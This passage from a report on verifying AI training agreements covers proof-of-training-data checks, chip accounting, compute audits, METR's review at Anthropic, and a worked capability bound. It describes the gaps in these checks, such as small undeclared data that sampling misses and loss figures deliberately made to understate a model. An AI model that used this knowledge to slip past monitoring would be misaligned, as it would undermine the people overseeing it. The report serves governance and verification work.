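Re-running is expensive, so Choi and colleagues add a cheaper test that the verifier can apply to every stretch. They found that a model briefly remembers text it has just trained on. For a piece of text d, they measure

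memory of d = (average loss on unseen text) − (loss on d).

This figure should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d, then fade. If there is no jump across a sample of the declared text, the model probably did not train on that text at the point recorded in the transcript. Checking 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% of the original training compute. For a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that is 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 180,000 GPU-hours on the chip used in earlier examples. Re-running stretches of training takes additional compute.

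The developer also has to commit to its data before training. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the data changes, and uses the hash to set the model's random starting parameters and the order of the data. This makes it very hard to find a different dataset later that fits the finished model equally well.

Choi and colleagues tried these tests on a 124-million-parameter model and on public Pythia checkpoints with up to 1 billion parameters. The tests caught every kind of false transcript described in earlier research. The memory effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, but weaker near the end of training. Choi and colleagues offer the tests as a starting point for others to attack and improve, and do not claim to have proved them secure.

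Sampling works best against large omissions. If a run has 1,000 stretches and the verifier re-runs 29 at random, it spends 2.9% of the training compute. When 10% of the stretches contain undeclared data, the chance of picking at least one of them is

1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 95%.

When only one stretch does, the chance is 2.9%. The verifier can use unusually large changes between checkpoints to decide where to look, but Choi and colleagues concede that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches. That is a serious gap for narrow skills. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens of risky biology text to try to restore their filtered models' knowledge, which would be 0.003% of a run of 10 trillion tokens. Proof-of-training-data can therefore support a claim about the bulk of a model's data much better than a claim that something was absent.

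The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, the stage responsible for many of the largest recent gains, because the developer can't commit in advance to data that the model will generate during training. Baker and colleagues discuss checking a model's ordinary use by re-running samples of it. This might also work for the model's attempts at reinforcement learning tasks, but such checks are still at the research stage.

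Verification is also demanding in practice, because the verifier needs hardware similar enough to reproduce the run and access to the data, code and weights, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest running the verification on an isolated computing cluster that both sides trust.

### Accounting for the chips

A genuine transcript of one run doesn't rule out another run elsewhere. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes checking individual chips for undeclared runs. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in its memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to match every saved copy to a declared training transcript. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could assemble a large unregistered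 cluster.

The number of chips to inspect depends on the size of the run. In a country with a million tracked chips, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over six months would occupy about 16,000 of them, or 1.6%. Inspecting 186 random chips gives a 95% chance of including at least one of those used in the run. If sixfold annual progress cut the requirement to 440 chips after two years, inspectors would need to sample about 6,800 for the same chance. These figures assume that every chip used in the run saved a readable copy. Shavit points out that manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many of them without the necessary security features.

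Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a related approach called compute accounting. A data centre shows what most of its chips were doing, until too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. They also estimate how much development the various tools need:

| Tool | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of training transcripts | high | under 1 year |
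| Re-running parts of declared work | medium | 1–5 years |
| Chips that can run models but not train them | medium | 1–4 years |
| Tamper-proof monitoring devices attached to AI chips | medium | 2–5 years |

The registry comes first because it only requires developers to keep records. Checking whether the records are true takes longer. Scher and Thiergart stress that access can partly replace technology, since inspectors who are allowed to read the code on a cluster don't need a special chip to determine what the cluster is doing. But a government may regard that code as one of its most sensitive secrets.

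Baker and colleagues reach a similar view of readiness. They describe six ways to verify an agreement: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure power use and similar signals, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They expect that a determined state could get around the three technical methods until research advances substantially. The methods that rely on people could start much sooner. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for its Gemini models, so a large secret training run would need many people to stay silent. It will need fewer as AI takes over more of their work, which will weaken this protection.

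These tools matter for diplomacy as well as enforcement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that states may be unable to agree on a rule unless they can verify compliance with it.

A less ambitious system could rely on audits. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish how they divide their compute, perhaps every two weeks, and let a third party check the underlying database. They consider their basic version too easy to get around, but argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. For a company with 500,000 chips, 6% is 30,000 chips, almost twice as many as a six-month training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs. Such an audit could confirm that a company had moved much of its compute away from research, but could not rule out that it had trained another large model.

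### Loss figures that understate a model

Companies normally want their models to look good, so a reported loss is more likely to overstate a model's capabilities than to understate them. A limit on loss, or an upper bound on capabilities based on loss, reverses that incentive. As Kaplan warned in response to OpenAI's proposal, a developer can make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model. The verifier would then set the upper bound too low.

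Larsen and colleagues suggest that the third party that prepares a shared test set also keep the text secret and run the test itself, so that developers could not train on the answers or choose text that suited them. They also suggest that auditors read the pretraining code and data, looking for choices that raise the loss but serve no other purpose.

The remaining remedy is for the auditor to train a copy of the model briefly, to bring out any ability that the developer has obscured, and measure the loss again. By the formula that Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated, 0.1% more training tokens should lower the loss of a model of Chinchilla's size by only about 0.00003. A much larger fall would be suspicious but not proof, because any model improves quickly on a kind of text it has rarely seen. The auditor should therefore give the same extra training to a model it already trusts and compare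 the two.

Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice blatant manipulation, but are less sure about borderline cases. A company may have good reasons to change its tokenizer, or to train for something other than predicting the next token, and either change can alter the loss. Some training choices might also raise the loss in a way that brief extra training can't undo. The verifier should therefore treat a low loss as stronger evidence than a high one, even after these checks.

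### METR's access to Anthropic

When a developer cooperates, outsiders can examine its records without waiting for new chips. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR saw performance data for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

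METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Detailed records evidently did not remove the uncertainty in measuring general ability, but they did help to explain the trend. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, a conclusion that would be hard to reach from public scores alone.

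Access also let METR question Anthropic's judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of that report and other internal data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers of the published assessment can't check most of this reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

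A rival government would want more than that. It would need its own inspectors, or others it trusted, to see the redacted evidence. METR also worked with data that Anthropic chose to share, which is reasonable when a company has invited the inspection. A verifier who suspected dishonesty would have to test the records as well as read them.

### A worked bound

Even a genuine and complete record leaves a wide range of possible abilities, as an invented case can show. A developer declares a new model pretrained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the verifier has confirmed the figure. An agreement bans models that can complete more than 25% of a fixed set of simulated break-ins. The verifier can't yet test the new model, but it has a curve fitted to models released 18 months earlier:

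score = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(log₁₀ C − 27))).

The curve reaches 50% at 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest model in the fit used 10²⁶ FLOP and scored 12%, so the curve is extrapolated beyond that point.

Putting 2 × 10²⁵ into the formula gives a score of 3%. This is too low, because the developer has had 18 months of better methods. The verifier needs the model's effective compute, the amount that the older methods would have required to reach the same ability. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, the central estimate by Ho and colleagues, effective compute is

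2 × 10²⁵ × 6^1.5 ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

and the predicted score is 26%. A cautious verifier might then allow for post-training as well. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training and longer thinking were together worth about ten times the compute. Multiplying by ten gives 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP and a score of 72%.

That last step may count the same gains twice. Ho and colleagues derived the sixfold rate from the benchmark scores of finished models, so it already includes improvements in post-training. The reference curve may include some of these improvements too. If the models on that curve could already reason at length, the full factor of ten is the new model's gain over an older kind of model that isn't in the comparison.

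Using the 2024 estimate of 2.8 times a year keeps the two gains separate, because it comes from loss on text and so excludes post-training. Over 18 months, that is a factor of 4.7. Multiplying by a further factor of ten gives 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a score of 49%. This is still an overestimate if the reference models had reasoning training.

| Assumption | Effective compute (FLOP) | Predicted score |
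|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3% |
| Sixfold a year | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | 26% |
| 2.8-fold a year, then tenfold for post-training | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 49% |
| Sixfold a year, then tenfold for post-training | 2.9 × 10²⁷ | 72% |
| Fiftyfold a year, the top of Ho and colleagues' range | 7.1 × 10²⁷ | 85% |

Leaving out the extra allowance would also be a mistake, because the sixfold rate is an average trend and a single model can gain far more. On the ECI, o1 scored 12.5 points above GPT-4o. Ten times the compute adds about 9 points, so o1's gain was equivalent to using more than twenty times the compute.

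By comparison, errors in the declared compute matter little. If the true compute were 30% higher than declared, the score in the second row would rise only from 26% to 30%.

### Adding the loss, the data list and the reinforcement learning log

Measuring the new model's loss removes the need to guess how much pretraining methods have improved. Suppose the verifier runs the model's pretrained checkpoint on a shared test set and gets the loss that the older methods would have reached with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Better pretraining methods then had the same effect as a fourfold increase in compute. Without this measurement, the factor could have been anywhere from 1 to about 350, based on 18 months of progress at Ho and colleagues' slowest and fastest rates. The predicted score is 10% if post-training adds no further gain and 45% if it adds a tenfold gain. This range doesn't depend on the developer's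 account of its compute, because the verifier can measure the loss directly.

The data list shows whether the comparison of losses is fair. If the new model and the reference models trained on a similar mix of data, the range of 10% to 45% still applies. If the new model trained on far more security research, it may be better at hacking than its average loss suggests, and the verifier should raise the top of the range.

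Lowering the upper bound on the grounds that the list contains no hacking material is much harder to justify. Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its improvement in hacking after Moonshot removed such material. The argument is stronger for factual knowledge that a developer filtered out from the start, as in O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiments.

The verifier might reduce the allowance from ten to three if the reinforcement learning log showed that the reference models had already had similar reasoning training, that the new run included no security tasks, and that its scores on held-out problems had levelled off. An allowance of three gives 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a score of 22%. The choice of three is a judgement, because nobody has a reliable formula for predicting skill on tasks outside the training set from such a log.

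The log also ends when the developer stops training. If other people can train the model further or build better software around it, the allowance of ten is appropriate again. The verifier therefore needs two upper figures, 22% for the model as it stands and 45% for the model as others might improve it. For a model with published weights, only the 45% figure is relevant.

Each of these figures is a central forecast under its own assumptions. When Apollo Research predicted scores from the compute of released models, its typical error was at least 10 points. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a 95% upper bound lies about 16 points above the forecast. This gives upper bounds of 38% for the model as it stands and 61% after further improvement by others.

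### Decisions the range can support

The same calculation can clear small runs. A run of 10²² FLOP takes about 7,000 GPU-hours, or ten chips for a month. At the fastest rate of progress and with the full tenfold allowance, its effective compute is 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its predicted score is 5%. Adding 16 points for error gives 21%, which is under the limit of 25%. The verifier could let such runs go ahead without testing, which would exempt a lot of academic research.

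A run of 10²³ FLOP would score 29% under the same assumptions, so the verifier would need to see more of its record.

This clearance applies only to models trained from scratch on text that no stronger model wrote. Anyone can fine-tune a frontier model within the same budget, so the verifier has to count the compute used to train the starting model and any model that supplied training data. The verifier also needs chip accounting to show that several small runs are not parts of one large run.

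The range can also help a verifier choose which models to test. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks for one company, so a verifier can't examine every model in that depth. It could rank models by the top of their ranges and start with the highest. Many of the errors would affect all the models similarly and so change their order little. If progress were faster than assumed, for example, every score would rise. Security tasks in a reinforcement learning log would move a model up the list. The verifier should also test a few low-ranked models at random to check whether the ranking works.

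The range isn't enough to certify that the new model lacks the ability. The best forecast for the model as it stands is 22%, below the 25% limit, but the upper bound is 38%, well above it. To bring the upper bound under the limit, the best forecast would have to be below about 9%, which corresponds to roughly 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute, less than the new model's pretraining alone.

Even a forecast of 9% would rest on the assumption that ability keeps rising smoothly, with no jump like the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest network.

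Shavit's proposal does not depend on such forecasts. Shavit wrote in 2023 that scaling laws could not yet reliably predict a model's capabilities. The checks that monitoring should make possible under the proposal include direct tests, some of them after fine-tuning the model on the task being tested. For a frontier model, a verified training record would let inspectors confirm that they are testing the model the developer trained, not a weaker substitute.
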